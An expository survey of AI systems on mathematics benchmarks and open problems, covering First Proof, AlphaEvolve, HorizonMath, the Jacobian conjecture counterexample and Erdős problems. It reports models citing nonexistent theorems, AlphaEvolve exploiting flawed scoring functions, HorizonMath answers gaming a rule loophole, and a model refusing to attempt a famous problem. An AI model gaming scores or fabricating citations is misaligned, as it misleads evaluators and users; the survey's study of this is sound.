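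That spring, for example, the model failed to count certain algebraic structures built from infinite series, a problem that an expert estimated would take 40 to 50 hours. Its solution looked orderly throughout, but it replaced the problem's definitions with a theory of "generalized scales" that did not apply. To support this, the model cited a nonexistent classification theorem by "M. Getz", and it arrived at the wrong answer, 2²⁹⁹.

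### Research questions that need proofs

For First Proof, whose first ten questions came from unpublished work, the organizers have now produced three batches.

| Batch | Longest human proof | Who ran the systems | Who judged the proofs | Best result out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 5 pages | Participants | Mathematicians, informally | At least 5 probably correct, by OpenAI's estimate |
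| June 2026 | 8 pages | The organizers | Two or three expert referees each | 6 or 7 |
| October 2026 | 12 pages | The organizers | Two or three expert referees each | 9 |

The February result involved a fair amount of human help. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the model was still in training. It solved two problems at first and, by OpenAI's estimate, at least three more as training went on. The researchers sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. They also asked it to expand some proofs after experts had commented, passed drafts between it and ChatGPT, and chose the best of several attempts for some problems. OpenAI first thought its proof for problem 2 was probably correct but later concluded it was wrong.

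First Proof's rules disallowed human mathematical input, but the organizers did not enforce them or formally grade the submissions. Some of the proofs were nearly impossible to check, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's Second Batch of Math Problems Test AI*. For the June batch, the organizers therefore ran four systems themselves: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses from university teams. Each system had 24 hours for all ten problems, with no further human input. Thirty specialists then refereed the proofs without knowing which system had written them.

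A proof passed if the referees found it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. Seven problems received at least one passing proof. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, the best system got six or seven basically right, which is a looser standard than entirely right. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test of automatic graders that uses 16 of these proofs. Only three of the 16 contained no errors, even though the test excluded the system with the most errors.

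The referees' reports are more informative than the totals. Many proofs gave routine steps in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes with a phrase such as "standard arguments" or a reference to a paper that doesn't contain the result. Three systems solved problem 2 by translating the proof of a similar problem that its author had published earlier. Several of these solutions copied the author's terms and labels without citing the paper. On problem 5, one system impressed the referees with an approach different from the human solution. No system made substantial progress on problem 4, in metric geometry.

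Here too, screening made the test harder than an ordinary sample of research questions. Before the organizers chose the ten problems, the authors tried them on several models for up to 30 minutes. *First Proof Second Batch* reports that none of the models solved any of the ten. The organizers discarded one candidate problem because a model immediately reduced it to a published result.

For October, the organizers changed the marking so that a wrong proof could lose points, while a blank page scored zero. They did this because somebody has to read a wrong proof to discover that it is wrong. If a correct proof earns one point and a hopeless one loses one, submitting raises the expected score only when the chance of success is above one half, so a system scores better if it can recognize its failed proofs and withhold them.

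GPT-6 Astra got seven problems right, and ProofCouncil, an academic harness, got nine. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* also reports results for the other three systems: MerLean got four right; Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, got three; and Humanize, which uses an open-weight model, got none. Siege submitted nothing for five of the problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that "right" again includes proofs with minor, easily corrected errors.

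Ten problems are too few to rank the two leaders with confidence. A system with an 80% chance of solving each problem would solve seven or fewer about 32% of the time and nine or ten about 38% of the time, so both results could easily have come from equally good systems. Abouzaid and colleagues warned in February that ten questions were too few for a benchmark. The rise over the three batches is only a rough measure, since the problems, the rules and the marking changed.

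A test of proofs can be much larger if it uses proofs that are already public and a machine grades the model's answers. *TCS-Bench* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 statements from papers at the main conferences in theoretical computer science. For each statement, the model receives the definitions and earlier results and has to write the missing proof. Removing some of those results can make a task harder. If the proof of theorem T uses lemma C, removing C forces the model to find and prove C itself or prove T another way.

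A cheap Gemini model with access to the published proof grades each attempt four times. An attempt counts as correct if the model accepts it at least three times. Opus 5 scored 33%, GPT 5.6 Pro scored 68%, and Google's Colosseum, a harness that combines two Gemini models, scored 71%.

The grader agreed with human experts on more than 90% of a set of 100 proofs. If it misjudges 10% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones, a true success rate t produces a measured rate of 0.9t + 0.1(1 − t). A measured 71% then corresponds to a true rate of about 76%, and a measured 33% to about 29%. Errors of that size would hardly affect the comparison between models. But a Gemini grader might miss the same flaws that a Gemini solver tends to produce, and that could affect the comparison.

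### Leaks, guesses and hints

A model can get a known problem right because the answer was in its training data. This was a particular concern with FrontierMath because OpenAI had 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. The evidence is fairly reassuring. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that in two runs GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 problems withheld from OpenAI and three of the other 28. And if GPT-6 Astra missed only one private problem in September 2026, it must have solved nearly all of those that OpenAI had never seen.

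The Leipzig questions are more likely to end up in training data. They have been public, without the answers, since June 2026, and every model in the September round came out after that. Many also draw on recent papers that later models will have in their training data. Stump and colleagues therefore expect scores to rise for reasons unrelated to mathematical ability, and think this may already have begun. The problem is worse for TCS-Bench, because its 300 proofs come from published papers.

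Guessing is a problem only for tests that check a final answer. The Leipzig contributors had instructions to make their answers unguessable, but several questions had only a few possible answers. Guesses based on working out small cases are harder to prevent. GPT-6 Astra scored 91 out of 100 in Leipzig and seven out of ten on First Proof, which fits the idea that proofs are harder than answers. But the two tests' problems differ too much for these scores to measure the effect of asking for a proof.

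As with exercises, the solver also knows that every problem in these tests has an answer. TCS-Bench also narrows down the material the solver has to consider. To keep the tasks short, a language model deletes sections of the paper that are irrelevant to the proof, so most of what remains may be useful. A researcher starting on the same theorem would have had to find that material in the whole literature.

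A test that contains only true statements cannot detect a model that tries to prove everything, because that habit doesn't lower the model's score. Paparas and colleagues cite *BrokenMath* as finding that even frontier models tried to prove false statements 29% to 70% of the time.

It is hard to say how much these hints help. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 of the 100 Leipzig questions, while ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra solved nine of 87 open problems in geometric analysis. But open problems are also harder, since the easier ones tend to get solved, so the lack of hints accounts for only part of the difference.

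### How soon research followed competitions

Garre and colleagues argued in April 2026 that success in competitions implies little about research ability. Their results support this for the models of that spring, which scored almost perfectly on the AIME and reached gold-medal level at the IMO but solved at most 6% of the research questions in Riemann-Bench.

The argument was a poor forecast. Nine correct proofs out of ten on First Proof came only 15 months after the first gold-medal scores. Todd had also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights, and thinks this made forecasts too low. Some of the apparent gap came from how the tests were designed. The Leipzig contributors and the First Proof organizers chose questions that models at the time tended to fail, and on such tests even moderate improvement looks dramatic.

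The timing doesn't prove that skill at olympiads produced skill at research, because code, web search and harnesses improved in the same months, and models ran for longer. But OpenAI describes its First Proof attempts as building on earlier reasoning models, including the one tested on the 2025 IMO problems, which suggests that methods developed for olympiad problems helped with research problems.

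In June 2026, the First Proof organizers wrote that finding good conjectures, definitions and frameworks is at least as important as proving things, and that they had no concrete proposals for measuring whether AI systems can do it. Epoch AI has moved to problems without known answers. In September 2026 it announced FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 problems that were all still open in August.

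## Searching for constructions and counterexamples

A Latin square of order 10 is a 10 × 10 grid in which every row and column contains each digit from 0 to 9 once. Two such squares are orthogonal if laying one on top of the other produces all 100 ordered pairs of digits. No one knows whether three squares of order 10 can all be orthogonal to one another. A computer could check any proposed set of three in a fraction of a second.

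Problems like this, where an object is hard to find but easy to check, suit language models because wrong candidates take little effort to reject. Nobody has to referee them, so a system can make thousands of attempts and keep only those that pass.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that led to the discovery of the hypercubes, on 67 problems. One was the kissing number, which is how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In the plane the answer is 6, as you can see with coins, and in ordinary space it is 12. In 11 dimensions the record was 592. A search for 593 goes like this:

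1. The user supplies a few simple programs that arrange 593 spheres of radius 1 around the central one, and a scoring function. For every two spheres whose centres are a distance d < 2 apart, the function adds a penalty of 2 − d, so a total of zero means that nothing overlaps.
2. A language model receives some of the better programs so far, along with any advice from the user, and writes variations on them.
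3. The system runs each new program for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds. The program tries to improve on the best arrangement so far, and its score is that of the best arrangement it reaches.
4. The system keeps the programs with the best scores, and the model varies those next.

AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres. The model writes search programs rather than placing the spheres itself, and a single slow call to it can produce a program that tests millions of arrangements.

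Georgiev and colleagues call this the "search mode". In the "generalizer mode", a program has to produce a good object for any size n, and its score is an average over many sizes. This is harder, but it can give a formula instead of a single example.

### The trial on 67 problems

AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other 8, according to Quanta Magazine. Some of the problems already had a proven best answer, which AlphaEvolve could at most match. The table gives some of the results.

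| Quantity | Better if | Best known before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions | larger | 592 | 593 |
| Side of a cube that holds 11 unit cubes | smaller | 2.9121 | 2.8945 |
| Upper bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem | smaller | 0.380927 | 0.380924 |
| Length of a sequence of +1s and −1s whose sum over positions d, 2d, 3d and so on always stays between −2 and 2 | larger | 1,160 | 380 |
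| Lower bound for the constant in the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality | larger | 1.5675 | 1.5080 |

Most of the improvements were well under 1%, and some were later surpassed. On a problem comparing sums and differences of sets of integers, AlphaEvolve raised a bound from 1.1447 to 1.1584, and mathematicians then raised it to 1.1731 with methods closer to the original ones. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert could have found any one of the results in a few months. His team needed a day or two for each, often in fields they did not specialize in.

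The prompts also contained much human knowledge. AlphaEvolve's sequence of +1s and −1s had reached only 200 terms before someone suggested a multiplicative pattern. In another experiment, it looked for small Nikodym sets in a finite plane with q² points. Without hints, it found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. The team then added to the prompt that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, many more when q is large. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and later the full number. This is unusually direct evidence that knowing what is achievable helps, as it does with exercises.

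### Exploiting the score

A loop that keeps whatever scores highest will also keep programs that score well only because of errors in the scoring function. In the team's first problem, AlphaEvolve had to propose a function for which certain integrals were large. The scoring function only approximated the integrals, and AlphaEvolve always ended up with a wildly irregular function for which the approximation was wrong and the score impossibly high. Georgiev and colleagues would now allow only step functions with fixed step widths. On other problems, AlphaEvolve exploited the fact that the scoring function checked a condition only at sample points.

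The HorizonMath benchmark gives a better idea of how often this happens. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, collected 103 unsolved problems and ten solved ones for calibration. A program checks each answer in one of three ways. For a problem that requires a better construction, the program measures the answer against the published record. For a problem about whether an object exists, as with the three Latin squares, it tests the proposed object for every required property. For a problem that requires an exact formula for a number, it compares the formula's value with the number, usually to 20 digits.

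The third kind of problem has a loophole. A model asked for a formula for an integral can return code that computes the integral numerically, which gives the right digits but adds no new knowledge. The rules forbid this, and a language model checks answers for violations. The last column of the table shows how many answers passed the first check but broke the rules.

| Model | Solved problems (of 10) | Unsolved problems (of 103) | Answers that broke the rules |
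|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 7 | 6 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 6 | 4 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 0 | 10 |

For each of these models, more than half of the answers that passed the first check broke the rules. The language model that enforces the rules also makes mistakes, so the exact shares are uncertain. The four open-weight models tested each solved one to three of the calibration problems and none of the others. These scores don't include GPT-6 or the Claude 5 models.

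Experts have verified the six new results. GPT-5.4 Pro found three of them: a way to overlap 128 thin triangles so that they cover less area, a better constant in an upper bound on Ramsey numbers, and an exact formula for an integral from a paper on spinors, which is about 1.77425. GPT-5.6 Sol Max found the same three and three more formulas, one for an integral of the Airy function and two from electromagnetism. The formula for the spinor integral is

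Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. It agrees with the integral to 140 digits, and Wang and colleagues also give a derivation. Without one, even such close agreement would only be very strong evidence. None of the six results settles whether an object exists.

### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map uses polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. For example, the map (x, y) → (x + y², y) has the inverse (x, y) → (x − y², y), which is also a polynomial map.

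The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map magnifies a tiny region around each point. It is the determinant of a square table that lists the rate of change of each output with respect to each input. In the example, the rows of the table are (1, 2y) and (0, 1), so the determinant is 1 everywhere.

If a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, applying one after the other returns every point to where it started, so their Jacobian determinants, which measure local magnification, multiply to 1. Both determinants are polynomials, and two polynomials can only multiply to 1 if both are nonzero constants. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller raised in 1939, is the converse, that every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse.

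A nonzero determinant only guarantees that points close together have different outputs. Similarly, if the sun were directly overhead and a car park's spiral ramp let light through, two cars side by side would cast separate shadows on the ground, but cars on different levels could cast shadows in the same place. According to the conjecture, a polynomial map with a constant nonzero determinant never gives two different points the same output.

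On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced on X that the conjecture was false. With u = 1 + xy, his map sends (x, y, z) to (f₁, f₂, f₃), where

f₁ = u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A reader has to check that the determinant is −2 everywhere and that the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all have the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0). The shared output means the map can't have an inverse.

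Checking the second fact by hand takes a few minutes. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), for instance, xy = −3/2 and u = −1/2, so f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, f₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 and f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

Computer algebra software can confirm the determinant, and Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, shows why it is constant. Let γ = 2 − 3xy − x²z and w = γu. Where x and γ are not zero, the map is a chain of five simpler steps:

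| Step | Magnification |
|---|---|
| (x, y, z) → (x, xy, x²z) | x³ |
| → (x, γ, u) | 1 |
| → (x, γ, w) | γ |
| → (γx, P, Q), with P = 4w − 3w² + 2γ and Q = w² − w³ + γw | 2γ² |
| → (γx, P/(γx), Q/(γx)²) | 1/(γx)³ |

The magnifications multiply to 2. The chain produces the outputs in the order f₃, f₂, f₁, and reversing the order changes the sign, which gives −2. A polynomial that equals −2 wherever x and γ are nonzero must equal −2 everywhere.

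Only the fourth step sends several points to the same place. In this step, w specifies a point on a certain curve, and γ specifies how far to move along the tangent there to reach the point (P, Q). Several tangents can pass through one point, just as two tangents to a circle pass through any point outside it. Gao credits this explanation to Speyer, who gave it four days after the announcement.

Other mathematicians soon extended the result. Gallagher published an infinite family of counterexamples the next day. Gao found new kinds in four and five dimensions, with help from Claude Fable 5 on the proofs. *A five-variable counterexample to the Hessian conjecture* (2026) applies Alpöge's map to a related conjecture. The Jacobian conjecture for two variables is still open.

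### How Claude found the map

*Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Alpöge credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with suggesting that he try the problem. According to *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), which checks the example in the proof assistant Isabelle, the announcement credits Claude Fable with "work leading to the map".

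The public did not know how Alpöge had prompted the model when Monash Lens published *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* that week. In August, Anthropic described how an employee had encouraged Claude during work on the Riemann hypothesis, mostly with variants of "keep going" and "believe in yourself". The company added in a footnote that a prompt with similar encouragement had helped Claude disprove the Jacobian conjecture. Gómez-Serrano also thought AlphaEvolve did better with phrases like "You can do this", though he did not know why. One possible reason is that models learn from their training text to treat famous problems as hopeless. Claude Opus 4.6's refusals to work on the AdaBoost question fit this explanation.

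The footnote does not explain how Claude got from the question to the map. Claude could have worked out a promising form by reasoning, searched with programs, or done both.

### What a search cannot settle

AlphaEvolve's arrangement of spheres proves that the kissing number in 11 dimensions is at least 593. The best upper bound is 868. Finding more arrangements can't lower it, because an upper bound applies to every possible arrangement.

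Sometimes a theorem makes it possible to prove a statement about all cases by finding one object. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies proved that any function with certain properties gives an upper bound on the density of every sphere packing in a given dimension. AlphaEvolve could therefore search for better functions, and in higher dimensions it improved on Cohn and Elkies's bounds, though not on the best later results. The Ramsey result in HorizonMath presumably works similarly, since it is an upper bound and a program could check it. In both cases, mathematicians first had to prove the general theorem.

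A failed search is weak evidence that no counterexample exists. AlphaEvolve found no counterexamples to Sidorenko's conjecture about graphs, Crouzeix's conjecture about matrices or several conjectures about the roots of polynomials. These conjectures may be true, or the search may be unable to reach their counterexamples. But a failed search can still be informative. In one problem about polynomials, the search kept stopping short of limits that Georgiev and colleagues had expected it to reach. They realized they had overlooked that the roots must sum to zero. They then conjectured sharper inequalities, which another mathematician, Tang, proved.

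Success on finite cases can mislead too. On a problem about sums and products modulo a prime p, AlphaEvolve seemed to beat the best known growth rate for primes around a billion. After analysing the construction, the team concluded that the advantage would disappear for much larger primes.

An evolutionary search also needs a score that rewards partial progress. One of the 67 problems was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. Counting the cylinders that touch would give the same score to an arrangement that almost works and one that is far from working. A score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better and faster.

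It is hard to think of a good score for the Jacobian conjecture. You could count the nonconstant terms in a map's Jacobian determinant, but every invertible polynomial map has a perfect score. There is also no obvious reason to expect a map with only one nonconstant term in its determinant to be close to a counterexample.

Some counterexamples are hard to check. The unit-distance result needs a proof because it concerns infinitely many sets of points. Wang and colleagues mention another OpenAI result from the summer of 2026, that some groups are not "sofic", meaning that finite permutations cannot approximate them. This also needs a proof because no computer can try every approximation.

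### Reasoning and blind search

AlphaEvolve still relies heavily on trial and error, but the language model directs it. Its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions of samples from a small model and did not improve with larger ones. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples and, unlike FunSearch, benefits from better models, though the benefit varies by problem. On one problem whose score was smooth and quick to compute, a small model needed about twice as many calls as a large one, but its calls cost so much less that it beat the published record for a few dollars. On Nikodym sets, the small model never found the most elaborate constructions.

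When a problem resembles a known theorem, the model may need hardly any search. On the Hausdorff–Young inequality, AlphaEvolve proposed the optimal function, a bell curve, within two rounds. An ordinary optimizer would have produced a list of numbers that traced a bell curve. But the answer was already in the literature, so the model probably recalled it.

The HorizonMath results are better evidence of reasoning on new problems, because the models did not go through AlphaEvolve's cycle of scoring and varying candidates. Each model had one attempt per problem, apart from some repeat runs by GPT-5.4 Pro.

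For the Jacobian conjecture, blind search over the coefficients looks hopeless. Terence Tao, who took part in the AlphaEvolve trial, explains why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog, What's new. The largest polynomial in the map has degree 7, and the Jacobian determinant of three such polynomials can have degree 18. A polynomial of degree 18 in three variables has 1,330 coefficients, and all but the constant must vanish. Three polynomials of degree 7 together have only 360 coefficients with which to meet these 1,329 conditions (Tao's post has 1,299, apparently a slip).

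This count only rules out choosing coefficients without any structure. By the same count, invertible maps of degree 7 would be almost impossible to find, but (x + y⁷, y, z) is one. A search with the right structure could be much smaller. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) starts from the fact that no output of an invertible polynomial map can be a product of two non-constant polynomials. If you find such a product that can serve as one output of a map with constant determinant, you have a counterexample. The third output of Alpöge's map is such a product, x(2 − 3xy − x²z). This method came after the map, so it doesn't tell us whether Claude used anything like it.

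## Solving old problems by connecting known results

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is an object that anyone can check without knowing where it came from. Most open problems require an argument instead, and the parts of that argument have often already been published, sometimes in another field. Language models train on far more mathematics than any person could read, and many of their early successes on open problems came from finding and connecting published results.

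### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, wrote more than 1,500 papers and posed questions in many of them, often with a cash prize for the first solution. Thomas Bloom's website cataloguing these questions, which he started in 2023, listed 565 solved and 652 open problems by August 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain that calling a problem on this list "open" roughly means that at least one professional looked online for a published solution and didn't find one. Few people may ever have tried to solve it. One reason, according to Andrew Sutherland of MIT in Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, is that most Erdős problems stand alone, so solving one need not have wider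 consequences. Mathematicians rarely bother to submit solutions of obscure Erdős problems to journals.

Terence Tao has argued that these many neglected problems suit machines. A specialist may spend months on each of a few chosen questions, whereas a program can try a whole list with little effort, even if nearly every attempt fails. The problems are also mostly in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where models have done better than in other areas, so they are prominent among AI results. Of 50 AI solutions to open problems listed in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), 14 are explicitly Erdős problems.

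Other Erdős problems have had decades of intense attention. In April 2026 Bloom published a list of ten favourites, partly because the first AI solutions had led some people to think all Erdős problems were trivial. One of them, the unit-distance problem, was resolved a month later.

### Ten solutions that already existed

One evening in October 2025, Sawhney was browsing Bloom's list and thought Problem 339 looked too easy to be open. He asked ChatGPT about it and got a reference to a published solution. He and Sellke, who was working at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find published solutions to nine more problems and partial results on another ten.

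GPT-5 found papers in which people had already solved ten Erdős problems. Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced on X that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", as quoted by the website Doocs.

The search was still useful because mathematicians had wasted time on listed problems that others had already solved. Old solutions can also be hard to find by keyword search. Google's Gemini found a solution to Problem 1089 in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, and nothing in the paper indicated that the remark answered a question of Erdős's.

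When someone reports that a model has solved an open problem, it helps to ask which of these it did:

- **Finding** a solution means returning an argument that someone has already published.
- **Adapting** a solution means changing the proof of a similar problem until it fits, as three systems did with problem 2 in First Proof's June batch.
- **Making** a solution means producing an argument whose decisive step nobody had used on the problem or its close relatives.

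It is easy to mistake a problem that was already solved for one that a language model has newly solved. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto posted a proof of Problem 333 that he and Liam Price had obtained from a model. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper.

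By January 4, the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, about when one product of factorials divides another. The problem statement on the website was vague, so it was at first unclear whether they had solved the version Erdős intended. A forum member known as KoishiChan, who had often found earlier papers behind claimed AI solutions, looked for one and found none. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes it as the first recognized case of an AI system autonomously solving an Erdős problem with no known earlier solution. Liu calls the problem minor and notes that known methods were enough to solve it. The result is therefore probably closer to adapting known mathematics than to making new mathematics.

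### The record of AI contributions

Tao started a public wiki that records what AI systems have contributed to the Erdős problems. It separates literature searches from new proofs, and full solutions from partial ones. Scientific American reported that by February 2026, AI had helped reclassify about 100 problems as solved, mostly by finding old papers. In at least two cases, a model had produced an original proof with little human input.

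The wiki comes with warnings against reading it as a scoreboard, because the problems differ enormously in difficulty, their open status is provisional, and people seldom report failed attempts. *From Solvers to Research* makes a similar point by contrasting the wiki, a record of varied activity, with First Proof, which has a fixed set of problems.

Even a fixed set of problems can produce a misleading percentage. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, 2026), a team led by Google DeepMind tried its system Aletheia on 700 problems that Bloom listed as open, and reported new solutions to four and existing solutions to nine. According to *From Solvers to Research*, 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include solutions that Aletheia found in existing papers and nobody has checked how many of the 700 were really open.

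### Nine results from 353 problems

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, reduced the uncertainty about correctness by requiring every proof to pass Lean. Their agent, AlphaProof Nexus, works as follows:

1. It receives a theorem in Lean with the word "sorry" in place of a proof. Lean accepts this word as a temporary placeholder.
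2. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafts a proof that breaks the theorem into smaller statements, some of which may still end in "sorry". Lean checks each draft and returns any errors.
3. AlphaProof, an earlier system trained on olympiad-level problems, tries to prove or disprove the missing pieces.
4. A cheaper model ranks the drafts, and later attempts build on the better ones. The run ends when a complete proof passes or after 3,000 rounds.

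The team ran the agent on all 353 Erdős problems that had a Lean statement at the time. It solved nine (2.5%), at a cost of a few hundred dollars each, not counting failed runs. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures (9%) from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a public catalogue of number patterns. Gemini had translated these conjectures into Lean, so the agent first had to prove that each formal definition produced the right opening terms.

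The nine solutions belong to seven numbered problems, because the team counted some parts separately. Two of the seven are still open. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that the agent settled two of the three parts of Problem 12 and only a variant of Problem 138.

Problem 125 is a good example of what the agent could do. Let A be the numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, and let B be the numbers that do so in base 4. If you add every member of A to every member of B, do the sums always make up at least some fixed share of the whole numbers, however far you count? The agent proved that they do not. The members of A below 3⁵ = 243 go up to 121, and the members of B below 4⁴ = 256 go up to 85, so the sums reach 206 and then skip to 243. Similar gaps appear whenever a power of 3 comes close enough to a power of 4, which happens infinitely often. The proof combines gaps at many scales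 to show that the share sometimes falls as close to zero as you like.

The best failed drafts often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. Others relied on supposedly well-known results that did not exist. A reader might miss such a gap in ordinary prose, but Lean doesn't accept a proof that contains one.

The elaborate design mattered less than the team had expected. In a later test on the nine solved problems, a simple loop between Gemini and Lean also solved them all, though at a higher cost on the hardest ones. The same loop with smaller models solved none.

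### Problem 1196

A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another. The primes are one example, and {2, 5, 9, 21} is another. Erdős measured the size of such a set by adding 1/(a log a) for every member a, where log is the natural logarithm. In 1935 he proved that no primitive set has a total above a certain fixed number. Jared Duker Lichtman later proved that the primes have the largest total, about 1.637.

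In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every member of the set is at least x, the upper limit on the total approaches 1 as x grows. Before 2026 the best proven limit, also Lichtman's, was about 1.399.

In spring 2026 Price gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro with no other information, as described in Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), and it produced a proof. Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, present several versions of the argument. One of them is easiest to picture as water flowing from each number to its divisors:

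1. Let the amount of water flowing through each number n be 1/(n log n). For each prime power q that divides n, send a share of this water to n/q. The share is log p / log n, where p is the prime of which q is a power. For n = 12, the prime powers are 2, 4 and 3, so 28% goes to 6, 28% to 3 and 44% to 4. The shares add up to 1 because log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12.
2. Under this rule, a large number receives almost exactly as much water from its multiples as it passes on. Above x, all the discrepancies together are at most a constant divided by log x.
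3. Water that passes through a member of a primitive set can afterwards reach only divisors of that member, and none of them is in the set. So no water passes through two members, and the set's total cannot exceed the flow from numbers of at least x to numbers below x, apart from the small discrepancies.
4. Each number m below x receives about 1/(m log x) from above. The sum of 1/m for all m below x is about log x, so the whole flow is about 1.

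The choice of shares in the first step is decisive. The numerators are values of the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool for studying the distribution of primes, and the shares define a Markov chain, a standard object in probability theory. But since 1935, work on primitive sets had in effect used another rule, which always divides by the largest prime factor and would send all the water from 12 to 4. This rule works for a wider class of sets than the primitive ones, and in that class the total can be about 1.78 times too large, so the rule alone couldn't have proved the conjecture.

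The problem had stayed open even though specialists had tried to solve it. Tao told Scientific American that the specialists had collectively made "a slight wrong turn at move one" (*An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*).

The new rule also works on other problems. A similar run of GPT-5.4 Pro proved a second conjecture from 1966, Problem 1217. Alexeev and colleagues, including Price, Lichtman and Tao, used the method to settle a revised form of the Banks–Martin conjecture and to give a shorter proof that the primes have the largest total. For the shorter proof, people supplied the downward chain and suggested two of the lemmas, with help from GPT-5.4 Pro. The model produced the first proof of Problem 1196, but people and the model together turned its argument into a general method.

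### The unit-distance conjecture

Refuting the unit-distance conjecture required techniques from much more distant areas of mathematics. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues give a shorter version of the model's proof that, for some fixed δ > 0, arbitrarily large sets of n points can have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs at distance 1.

Erdős's rescaled grid and the model's construction are both easier to understand if each grid point (a, b) represents the complex number a + bi. Two grid points are √65 apart if their difference satisfies a² + b² = 65. There are 16 such differences, including 1 + 8i and 4 + 7i, so most points in a large grid have 16 neighbours at distance √65 but only 4 at distance 1. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 puts those 16 neighbours at distance 1.

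There are so many because 65 = 5 × 13, and both primes split into two factors in this number system: 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Each further prime that splits doubles the number of neighbours but also makes the distance longer, so the grid has to be larger. When Erdős balanced the two effects, the number of neighbours grew more slowly than any fixed power of n.

The new construction replaces a + bi with numbers from larger systems, called number fields, that also contain square roots such as √5 and √13. The relevant fields have f complex coordinates for each number, and f can be as large as you like. In suitable fields, a single prime such as 101 splits into f pairs of factors, and each pair offers a choice. The number of neighbours then grows like s^f for some s > 1, while the number of points grows like C^f for some larger C. If n = C^f, then

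s^f = n^(log s / log C)

so each point has, on average, a fixed positive power of n neighbours. The conjecture said that this was impossible.

In most families of fields, quantities called the discriminant and the class number grow so fast with f that they cancel the gain. But algebraic number theorists had known since the 1960s, from work by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich, how to build infinite towers of fields that limit this growth. They also knew how to make a chosen prime split in every field of the tower.

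The points also have f complex coordinates, but they must end up in a plane. The proof uses fields in which a number with absolute value 1 in one coordinate has absolute value 1 in all of them. Keeping only one coordinate of each point therefore places the points in a plane and leaves neighbours at distance 1.

Erdős used more and more primes in a fixed number system, whereas the model's proof keeps the primes fixed and enlarges the number system. In the example Alon and colleagues work out, δ is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, too small to make a visible difference for any number of points you could draw. It still refutes the conjecture, because the conjecture concerned growth as n increases without limit. Mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

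### Why specialists had not found it

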